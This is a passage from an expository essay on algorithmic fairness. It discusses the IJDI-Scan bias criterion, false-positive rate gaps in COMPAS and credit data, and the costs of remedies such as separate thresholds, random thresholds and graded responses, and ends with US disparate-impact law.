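In Experiment 2, Menghani and colleagues tested whether the program could detect biased predictions. They fitted a model to the COMPAS data, treated its estimates as the true risks and drew new outcomes from them. They then randomly chose a subgroup defined by age, sex and race, and multiplied its members' predicted odds of reoffending by a fixed factor. The factors ranged from 1.35, which turns a true risk of 40% into a prediction of 47%, to 20. They ran the program 200 times at each setting and measured how much the subgroup it returned overlapped with the altered one.

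The program found severe bias more easily than subtle bias. When the bias was subtle, intermediate values of λ worked best. With λ at zero, the program tended to return subgroups whose false-positive rates were high because their risks were high. With a very large λ, the small differences in risk counted as justification for the bias. The results were almost the same when the program estimated the true risks from the data.

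Menghani and colleagues conclude that intermediate values of λ outperform both error-rate balance and risk-adjusted regression. The comparison with the regression is doubtful because they used a very large λ to represent it. The regression, which is Jung and colleagues' method, compares people with equal true risks, and in Experiment 2 the altered subgroup received more flags than equally risky people outside it. The regression should therefore be able to detect the bias, although an auditor would first have to name the subgroup. The experiment also cannot establish which λ is fair, because it measured only how well each value helped find a bias the researchers had planted.

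On the real COMPAS scores with λ at zero, the program first returned defendants with more than five earlier offences and then, after the researchers corrected the scores' effect on that subgroup, defendants under 25. Both subgroups have high rearrest rates. With λ at 1, the second subgroup it returned was women under 25 facing felony charges. Their FPR was less extreme, but their risk was also not much higher than other people's. With λ at 3 or more, the program found no violations.

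The gap between black and white defendants is close to the limit when λ is 2. If we estimate risk only from whether COMPAS flagged a person, ProPublica's counts give an average risk of 47.5% among black negatives and 35.9% among white negatives. The limit is 23 points, and the recorded gap is 21. For violent rearrest, where the base rates differ by 4.8 points, a λ of 2 would allow about 10 points, half the recorded gap. That gap would be within the limit only if λ were above 4, which would require missing a violent reoffender to be more than three times as bad as a false positive (with C_D still at one false positive).

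In the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people, the program still found violations with λ set to 10. Many of the subgroups it found combined small bank balances with long loans. Menghani and colleagues suggest that credit agencies may apply sharp cutoffs to such traits. But they took the predictions from one model and the "true" risks from another, so disagreement between the models could explain some of the violations.

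### Who should set λ

Menghani and colleagues call the choice of λ perhaps the criterion's most important limitation. They ask whether the person who chooses it represents the people whom the decisions affect, and suggest collecting preferences from many groups. Alternatively, an auditor could report results for a range of values and let readers judge. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) proposes having experts choose between pairs of classifiers and inferring from their choices how they trade accuracy against gaps between groups. None of these methods settles whose preferences should count. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) plots the possible compromises between a bank's profit and fairness to borrowers in a lending example, but it also offers no principled way to choose among them.

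Surveys suggest that people would choose very different values. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 Americans how to share out free rides to court in a place where black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Most respondents would accept fewer court appearances overall to give more rides to black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave black clients about half the rides, but preferences varied widely within each party.

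In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) found much less willingness to give up accuracy. They surveyed 777 people in the United States, asking each about one kind of decision. Given a choice between accuracy and less bias, 80% favoured accuracy in prison sentencing, 78% in medical insurance, 75% in mortgage lending and 68% in hiring. Many participants considered inaccurate decisions unfair in themselves.

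However, the second survey is weak evidence about the 51/49 case, because it tested a preference for brunettes, which has none of the history of racial discrimination, and the only way to remove that bias was to accept highly incorrect results. In the 51/49 case, releasing everyone would raise the number of mistakes by only 2%. Disagreement about λ also matters less there, because any value below 50 rules out the 100-point gap. It matters much more for COMPAS, where the verdict changes between a λ of 1 and a λ of 3.

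### Why the limit is linear

The limit is a straight line because Menghani and colleagues assume that the harm of a disparity is proportional to its size. Under this assumption, the policymaker who answered 35% for rates of 40% and 20% should also accept a common rate of 75% in place of rates of 100% and 0%. Someone could reasonably give the first answer and reject the second. Menghani and colleagues propose asking about several pairs of rates, but they then fit a straight line to the answers, which averages out any departure from proportionality.

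*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) instead uses a penalty that grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap makes it four times as bad. Suppose a squared penalty agrees with the linear one for a 20-point gap, as in the policymaker's answer. For a difference in risk of d points, the largest gap allowed is then the square root of 40d:

| Difference in risk | Linear limit, λ = 2 | Limit with a squared penalty |
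|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | 8.9 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 98 points | No limit in practice | 63 points |

The squared penalty is more lenient when the difference in risk is small and stricter when it is large. It would even rule out the 100-point gap that Menghani and colleagues want to allow between groups with risks of 99% and 1%. Neither version allows a gap anywhere near 100 points when the risks are 51% and 49%.

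Linear penalties are appealing partly because they are convenient. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also subtract a penalty for disparity from the value of a policy, though in their formula a larger λ increases the penalty. They use the absolute size of the gap because the best policy can then be computed quickly. A squared penalty is harder to handle, and the problem becomes intractable if any utility function is allowed. For IJDI-Scan, the linear form makes it possible to give each person a separate expected chance and add up the results. The benefit side of the calculation is also linear, because it multiplies each error by a fixed weight. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) notes that this common way of modelling people's interests is an assumption.

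### Crediting negatives with the benefit of a flag

The derivation counts an expected benefit from flagging people who turned out to be negative, which is odd because flagging them prevented nothing. It assigns each of the 490 mistaken flags in group A a 51% chance of having prevented a reoffence.

A defender can reply that the institution could not tell these people from the positives when it decided, so their average risk measures how much reason it had to treat the groups differently. But then it is unclear why the benefit should be added up over negatives alone, since flagging group A also affects its 510 positives. If we count the benefit over the whole group and still compare it with the disparity among negatives, the extra benefit in the 51/49 case rises from 10 units to 20, and the limit from 4 points to about 8. The change would be small for rare outcomes, where nearly everyone is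 a negative, and large for very common ones.

A more serious problem is that the limit depends on differences in benefit, even when flagging does harm in both groups. Suppose everyone in A has an 11% risk, everyone in B has a 1% risk and the right threshold is 50%, so nobody should be flagged. With λ at 2, a faulty system could still wrongly flag 20% of A's negatives and none of B's without violating the limit, because the ten-point difference in risk allows a 20-point gap. An auditor would need a separate check of the scores and the threshold to catch this.

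The limit offers some protection against errors in the records. In the earlier example of heavier policing, a two-point error in the records produced the whole 100-point gap. That gap would still exceed the limit, since a recorded difference of two points allows a gap of only four. But a larger error would allow a larger gap, because the limit depends on the recorded difference, whether or not that difference is real.

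### How little utility is at stake near the threshold

The case for a limit is stronger if equal treatment costs little. Suppose the threshold reflects the costs of errors. The expected cost of making the wrong decision about a person with risk r is then

|r − t| × (C_FP + C_FN)

In the 51/49 case, if every error counts equally, releasing a member of group A adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 expected mistakes. Releasing all 1,000 adds 20, raising the total from 980 to 1,000. In the other example, releasing the people with a 99% risk would add 0.98 expected mistakes each, or 980 in total.

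*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in medical data on about 18,000 US patients. Guidelines imply that screening is worthwhile above a diabetes risk of about 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index was badly calibrated by race. Among Asian patients it rated at 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes. Adding race and ethnicity corrected the estimates, but the average gain was worth only about $1.50 per patient if a screening costs $100.

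The gain was small partly because the recommendation stayed the same for most patients, including 84% of Asian patients and 97% of black patients. The patients whose recommendation changed were also close to the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening are nearly equal. In the 51/49 case, by contrast, equal treatment changes the decision for half of all the people, so the loss is small only because they are close to the threshold.

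Coots and colleagues conclude that good reasons to leave race out, such as avoiding a loss of trust in medicine, might outweigh the small gain from including it. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that leaving race out would harm patients of every race, because doctors make better decisions when they use everything that predicts illness. Coots and colleagues agree that discarding information does some harm, but they also estimate how much, which is necessary for weighing that harm against other values.

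Coots and colleagues' result depends on the threshold being where the benefits and costs of screening balance. If a tight budget allowed screening for only the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would be about 6%, and many people just below it would lose a substantial benefit. The researchers estimate that using race would then benefit minorities roughly ten times as much as it does when the threshold is at the balance point.

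The same caution applies to the 20 units in the 51/49 case, which are the difference between two much larger numbers. Releasing group A avoids needlessly detaining 490 people but frees 510 who will reoffend. These effects nearly cancel only if the two errors are about equally bad. If a missed reoffender is 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention, the right threshold is 40%, and releasing group A does a net harm of 275 units. Someone who disagrees with the institution about how bad each error is will therefore also disagree that little is at stake.

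### What a common standard is worth

A defender of the single threshold can accept that little utility is at stake and still object to treating people differently by group. Biswas, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, add that an adjustment for one group can harm another that nobody was checking. For example, equalizing outcomes by race might disadvantage women of the advantaged race. In their experiments on simulated and real data, putting more weight on equality between groups made more decisions differ from those a single threshold would produce.

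Biswas and colleagues measure this departure as the share of people whose decision differs from the one under the chosen threshold. By that measure, releasing everyone is an equally large departure in the 51/49 and 99/1 cases because it changes the decision for half of the people in each, even though the expected cost is 49 times as large in the 99/1 case. Their measure suits someone who thinks each departure from the standard is wrong in itself, however close the person is to the threshold. Menghani and colleagues' calculation omits any such wrong, just as an ordinary calculation of error costs omits the harm of disparity.

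The objection is strongest when risks vary within the groups. If the institution detains people in group B with a 50.5% risk but releases people in group A with a 51% risk, those it detains can complain that it treated them more harshly than more dangerous people. Their complaint holds even though the loss of expected utility is small, because each of them loses their liberty.

In the 51/49 case, however, a single standard can treat both groups equally, because a threshold of 52% for everyone would release both. Since both thresholds are common standards, an institution that keeps the 50% threshold must justify the 100-point gap by the 20 mistakes it avoids.

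## Ways to reduce the disparity and what they cost

An institution that considers its gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) too large can shrink it in several ways, with very different drawbacks. The table shows the results of some of them for the bell-curve groups used earlier, with base rates of 51% and 49%, a standard deviation of 5 points and 1,000 people in each group. Each false positive or false negative counts as one mistake.

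| Rule | FPR in A | FPR in B | FPR gap | Mistakes among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold for everyone | 53.9% | 38.2% | 15.7 points | 919 |
| 52% for A, 50% for B | 38.1% | 38.2% | 0.2 points | 922 |
| 55% threshold for everyone | 18.2% | 9.6% | 8.6 points | 950 |
| 60% threshold for everyone | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.7 points | 988 |
| 50% threshold, better predictors (standard deviation of 10 points) | 45.9% | 38.2% | 7.6 points | 840 |
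| Random threshold between 40% and 60% for each person | 52.3% | 42.9% | 9.4 points | 951 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

### Separate thresholds

Raising A's threshold to 52% almost closes the gap, as in the earlier comparison, and adds only about three mistakes.

Menghani and colleagues tried separate thresholds on the COMPAS scores, which they first converted into probabilities of reoffending:

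| Threshold for black defendants | Threshold for others | FPR, black | FPR, others | FPR gap | True-positive rates (black, others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 44.8% | 22.0% | 22.8 points | 72.0%, 49.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 34.3% | 22.0% | 12.3 points | 62.8%, 49.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 44.8% | 32.5% | 12.3 points | 72.0%, 61.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 34.3% | 32.5% | 1.8 points | 62.8%, 61.0% |

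Changing either group's threshold alone cuts the gap to 12.3 points. Raising the threshold for black defendants wrongly flags about 190 fewer of them, while lowering it for the other defendants wrongly flags about 230 more of them. The same reduction in the gap can therefore come from helping one group or from only harming the other.

Making both changes nearly closes the gap. By ProPublica's counts, the rule then stops flagging about 360 black defendants, 48% of whom had a new arrest, and starts flagging about 390 other defendants, 41% of whom did. (Both percentages are somewhat too high because of the error in ProPublica's file.) Total mistakes rise by about 2%, from roughly 2,500 to 2,550 among 7,214 defendants. But the rule flags some people who are less likely to be rearrested than some it doesn't flag, which is the main objection to separate thresholds.

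Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, estimate how much reducing the disparity harms public safety. They weigh the violent crimes a rule prevents against a fixed cost for each detention, so without a fairness requirement the best rule applies a single threshold to everyone. They prove that if false-positive rates must be equal, the best rule still uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group.

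The proof starts with any other rule that has equal FPRs. In at least one group, that rule must detain some people while releasing others who are riskier. Releasing a low-risk person lowers the FPR by more than detaining a high-risk person raises it, because the low-risk person is more likely to be a negative. The institution can therefore release some low-risk people and detain a larger number of high-risk people without changing the FPR. The number of detained negatives stays the same, so the increase in detentions consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime.

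The paper then uses data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County to compare rules that each detain 30% of defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested for violence, a single threshold detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. When the false-positive rates were equalized, 14% of the detainees were people the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%. Given the earlier base rates of 21% and 12%, this increase means very roughly 15 more people rearrested for violence over two years. These effects are larger than in the bell-curve example because the two groups' risks differ by much more than two points, so the thresholds have to move further.

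Separate thresholds can also harm both groups. If the best threshold is the same for everyone, equalizing FPRs usually sets one group's threshold too high and the other's too low. Raising the threshold for black defendants and lowering it for white defendants releases some black defendants whose risk justifies detention and detains some white defendants whose risk does not. Much of the crime resulting from those releases falls on black communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in a later version of their paper that formal fairness requirements often leave everyone worse off than some available alternative. They also mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups.

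This calculation gives no weight to the disparity itself. Someone who does give it weight, as Menghani and colleagues do, could accept three extra mistakes to remove a 15.7-point gap and still reject a 7% rise in violent crime.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues study models that predict heart disease and strokes to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Models trained to reduce differences between groups typically brought no group more benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. One reason is that training to reduce these differences can make the scores miscalibrated. A shared threshold on the scores then amounts to different thresholds on true risk for different groups, even though the institution never openly chose them. The results assume that the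 recorded outcomes are equally accurate for every group and that the institution has enough resources to treat everyone above the threshold.

Thresholds cannot always make FPRs exactly equal, because many people may share a score. In the 51/49 case, every threshold gives each group an FPR of either 0% or 100%. Unless the institution chooses at random among people with the same score, it can equalize the FPRs only by flagging everyone or nobody. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) studies a different requirement, that flags and non-flags be equally reliable in every group. It shows that the most accurate way to flag a fixed share of a group is to flag everyone above some score and a random selection of people with exactly that score.

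The choice of which measure to equalize also matters. McConvey and colleagues tested separate thresholds that aimed to flag half of each group of students. Here a false positive is a flagged student who would have succeeded. The FPR rose from 7.9% to 37.1% for domestic students and from 1.9% to 50.0% for international students. The shares flagged became much closer, but the FPR gap doubled and changed direction. The system also flagged more than half of the students, far more than the college's advisers could see.

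### Moving the common threshold

Moving the threshold away from most people's risks also shrinks the gap, but it causes more mistakes. When the threshold rises from 50% to 60% in the bell-curve example, false positives fall from 459 to 19, but missed positives rise from 459 to 969, so total mistakes rise from 919 to 988. Flagging nobody would cause 1,000 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 40% also produces 988 mistakes, but most of them are false positives.

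Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% means treating a false positive as 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, rather than equally bad. If the institution agrees with that weighting, it should have used 60% anyway. Otherwise, it is applying to everyone a threshold it considers wrong in order to reduce the gap between groups. Unlike separate thresholds, though, a 60% threshold still holds both groups to the same standard.

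McConvey and colleagues tested a method that searches for one threshold to balance accuracy against equal rates of flagging, and they describe it as "a weak fairness lever". When it flagged fewer students, the false-positive rate fell from 7.9% to 5.2% for domestic students and stayed at 1.9% for international students, so the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 3.3. But the system missed 49.9% of the domestic students who did not succeed, up from 43.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone checking only accuracy would not have noticed that more struggling students were going without help.

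### Better predictors

Better predictors spread out people's estimated risks, which can reduce both the gap and the number of mistakes. In the bell-curve example, doubling the standard deviation from 5 points to 10 roughly halves the gap and cuts the mistakes from 919 to 840. The institution can use better predictors without treating equally risky people differently.

Such predictors are hard to find. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a new model on the Broward County data because the COMPAS scores were not designed for that county. The AUC rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, and the single threshold still produced FPRs of 32% and 14%. Adding race did not improve the model. More detailed information might help, but it costs money to collect and may intrude on people's privacy.

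Better prediction can also create a gap. Suppose the base rates are 21% in group A and 19% in group B, and the threshold is 25%. A model that uses only group membership flags nobody, so both FPRs are zero. New information shows that half of A has a 2% risk and half has a 40% risk, but nothing similar is available for B. If A has 1,000 people, the model now flags 500 of them, including 300 of A's 790 negatives, so A's FPR rises to 38% while B's stays at zero. The model also correctly flags 200 of A's 210 positives, so the new information may be well worth using despite the 38-point gap.

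Better predictors cannot correct biased outcome data, such as arrest records inflated by heavier policing. The false-positive gap measured against those records may shrink while the model's predictions remain unfair to the people police watch most closely.

### Random thresholds

For the 51/49 case, Menghani and colleagues consider drawing a random threshold for each person. If every value from 40% to 60% is equally likely, someone with a 51% risk has a 55% chance of being at or above the threshold, and someone with a 49% risk has a 45% chance. The FPR gap therefore falls from 100 percentage points to 10.

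The proof is short. Suppose everyone in A has risk p_A, everyone in B has a lower risk p_B, and the threshold θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b. Then

FPR_A − FPR_B = Pr(θ ≤ p_A) − Pr(θ ≤ p_B) = Pr(p_B < θ ≤ p_A) ≤ (p_A − p_B) / (b − a)

The rule treats the two groups differently only when the threshold lands between their risks. The chance of that is at most the difference in risk divided by the width of the interval. A 20-point interval therefore limits the gap to five times the difference in risk. To meet Menghani and colleagues' limit with λ at 2, the interval would have to be 50 points wide, for example from 25% to 75%.

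When risks vary within the groups but all lie inside the interval, the chance of a flag rises linearly with risk. The FPR gap then equals the difference between the two groups' average risks among negatives, divided by the interval's width. For the bell curves, this gives 9.9 points. The table shows 9.4 because a few people's risks lie outside the interval.

Random thresholds remove most of the benefit of prediction in the 51/49 case. On average, A has about 270 false positives instead of 490, and B has about 230 instead of none. Total mistakes rise from 980 to 998, bringing back 18 of the 20 mistakes that the sharp threshold avoided. In the bell-curve example, random thresholds add about as many mistakes as a fixed 55% threshold does and leave a slightly larger gap.

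The main objection is that people with the same risk can receive different treatment for no reason. Two people with a 50% risk would get different decisions half the time. If one person's risk is 55% and another's is 45%, there is about a 6% chance that the institution releases the riskier person and detains the safer one. Menghani and colleagues consider added randomness undesirable for this reason, but they note that courts already have some, since defendants may get a harsh or a lenient judge by chance.

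Varying the threshold randomly between judges works less well than drawing a separate threshold for each person. If one draw set the threshold for everyone in the 51/49 case, there would be a 10% chance of a 100-point gap and a 90% chance of no gap. The average gap would still be 10 points, but a judge whose threshold was 50% would detain everyone from group A and nobody from group B, and lenient judges elsewhere would not help the people in that courtroom.

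### Graded responses and second reviews

An institution can avoid a lottery by increasing the burden gradually with risk. Suppose the burden rises steadily from nothing at a 40% risk to its full level at 60%. Someone with a 51% risk then bears 55% of the full burden, and someone with a 49% risk bears 45%. The difference between the groups is 10 points, the same as with random thresholds, but people with equal risks receive equal treatment.

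Detention cannot be divided so finely, but a court can add a middle level. Suppose it releases people below 45%, supervises those from 45% to 55%, and detains the rest, and that supervision is half as burdensome as detention. In the 51/49 case, everyone is supervised and the gap disappears. In the bell-curve example, the gap in average burden on negatives is the average of the FPR gaps at 45% and 55%, or 9.6 points instead of 15.7. Putting one of the cutoffs at 50% would bring back some of the sharp difference, in proportion to the change in burden at that cutoff.

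The drawback is that the court supervises people it would otherwise have released. In the bell-curve example, these people have risks between 45% and 50%, and they include about a third of the negatives in A and a slightly larger share in B. The court also supervises people with risks between 50% and 55% instead of detaining them, which is easier on them but prevents fewer crimes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that replacing detention with supervision, or offering services to people on release, might be fairer and more effective. They describe a Virginia trial that randomly assigned pretrial agencies to use supervision guidelines based on risk. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and the released defendants were less risky on average. In a Philadelphia trial, a risk tool reduced the burden on people under supervision without significantly increasing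 reoffending. These results suggest graded responses can work, but they concern defendants overall and do not show whether gaps between groups shrank.

A second review of people near the threshold helps if the reviewer learns something new. Suppose reviewers in the 51/49 case find that half of each group is 20 points riskier than the group's average and half is 20 points safer. With a 50% threshold, the FPRs become 29.6% in A and 30.4% in B, and the mistakes fall from 980 to 600. If the reviewer learns nothing useful, the decisions may be as arbitrary as a lottery or reflect the reviewer's prejudices. Reviews are also most expensive where the gap is largest, because more people are near the threshold. In the bell-curve example, about 44% of people have risks within three points of the 50% threshold, and in the 51/49 case everyone does.

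McConvey and colleagues tested an automatic rule for borderline cases, which offers indirect evidence about such reviews. For students whose estimated chance of success was between 40% and 60%, the rule overrode the model's predictions and flagged everyone except those in the smallest group. This favored international students, the smaller group, even though the model already flagged them less often. The FPR rose from 7.9% to 11.7% for domestic students and fell from 1.9% to 1.7% for international students, so the gap widened from 6 points to 10.

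Among the 42 students whose gender was unknown, the FPR fell from 33% to 28% under the rule. The counts behind those rates imply that only one fewer successful student was flagged, while three more struggling students went unflagged. When the researchers gave the benefit of the doubt based on the observed disparity instead of group size, the residency gap became smaller than it was originally. Decisions on borderline cases can therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on which group the reviewer favours.

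### When correcting one group worsens another's position

An institution that lowers one group's false-positive rate may create a disparity for another group. Suppose three groups have the same number of negatives and false-positive rates of 45%, 35% and 25%. The middle group's rate equals the average of the other two. If the institution lowers the first group's rate to 30%, that average falls to 27.5%, which leaves the middle group's rate 7.5 points above it even though the group's treatment has not changed.

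Menghani and colleagues report this problem in a method that runs IJDI-Scan repeatedly and raises the threshold for each subgroup it finds until the violation disappears. The evidence of remaining violations usually weakened as they corrected more subgroups, but not always. In the German credit data with λ at 10, the score for the strongest violation rose from 2.7 to 14.5 after the first correction. The correction may have caused the increase by lowering the false-positive rate outside the second subgroup the scan found. The scan may also have missed that subgroup the first time.

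The second group can also become worse off in absolute terms if the institution has to flag a fixed number of people. In the Broward County comparison, every rule detained 30% of defendants, so for each black defendant released to equalize the FPRs, a white defendant was detained instead. Without a fixed total, the institution could raise one group's threshold and leave the other's alone, but it would miss more positives.

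### The legal position in the United States

US law restricts separate thresholds, and federal agencies now do less to make institutions reduce disparities. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, and *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions (Corbett-Davies and Goel). In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). Employment claims remain possible because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In lending, under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule effective July 21, 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact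 claims (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The rule also restricts credit programmes that select customers by race or sex (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). Civil rights and community groups challenged it in court in October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The housing department's 2013 rules recognize disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Federal Register, 2026), but in January 2026 the department proposed withdrawing them, which would leave the courts to decide how to assess the claims. Mortgage lenders can still face claims under that Act, and the lending rule does not change state laws that allow them (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).
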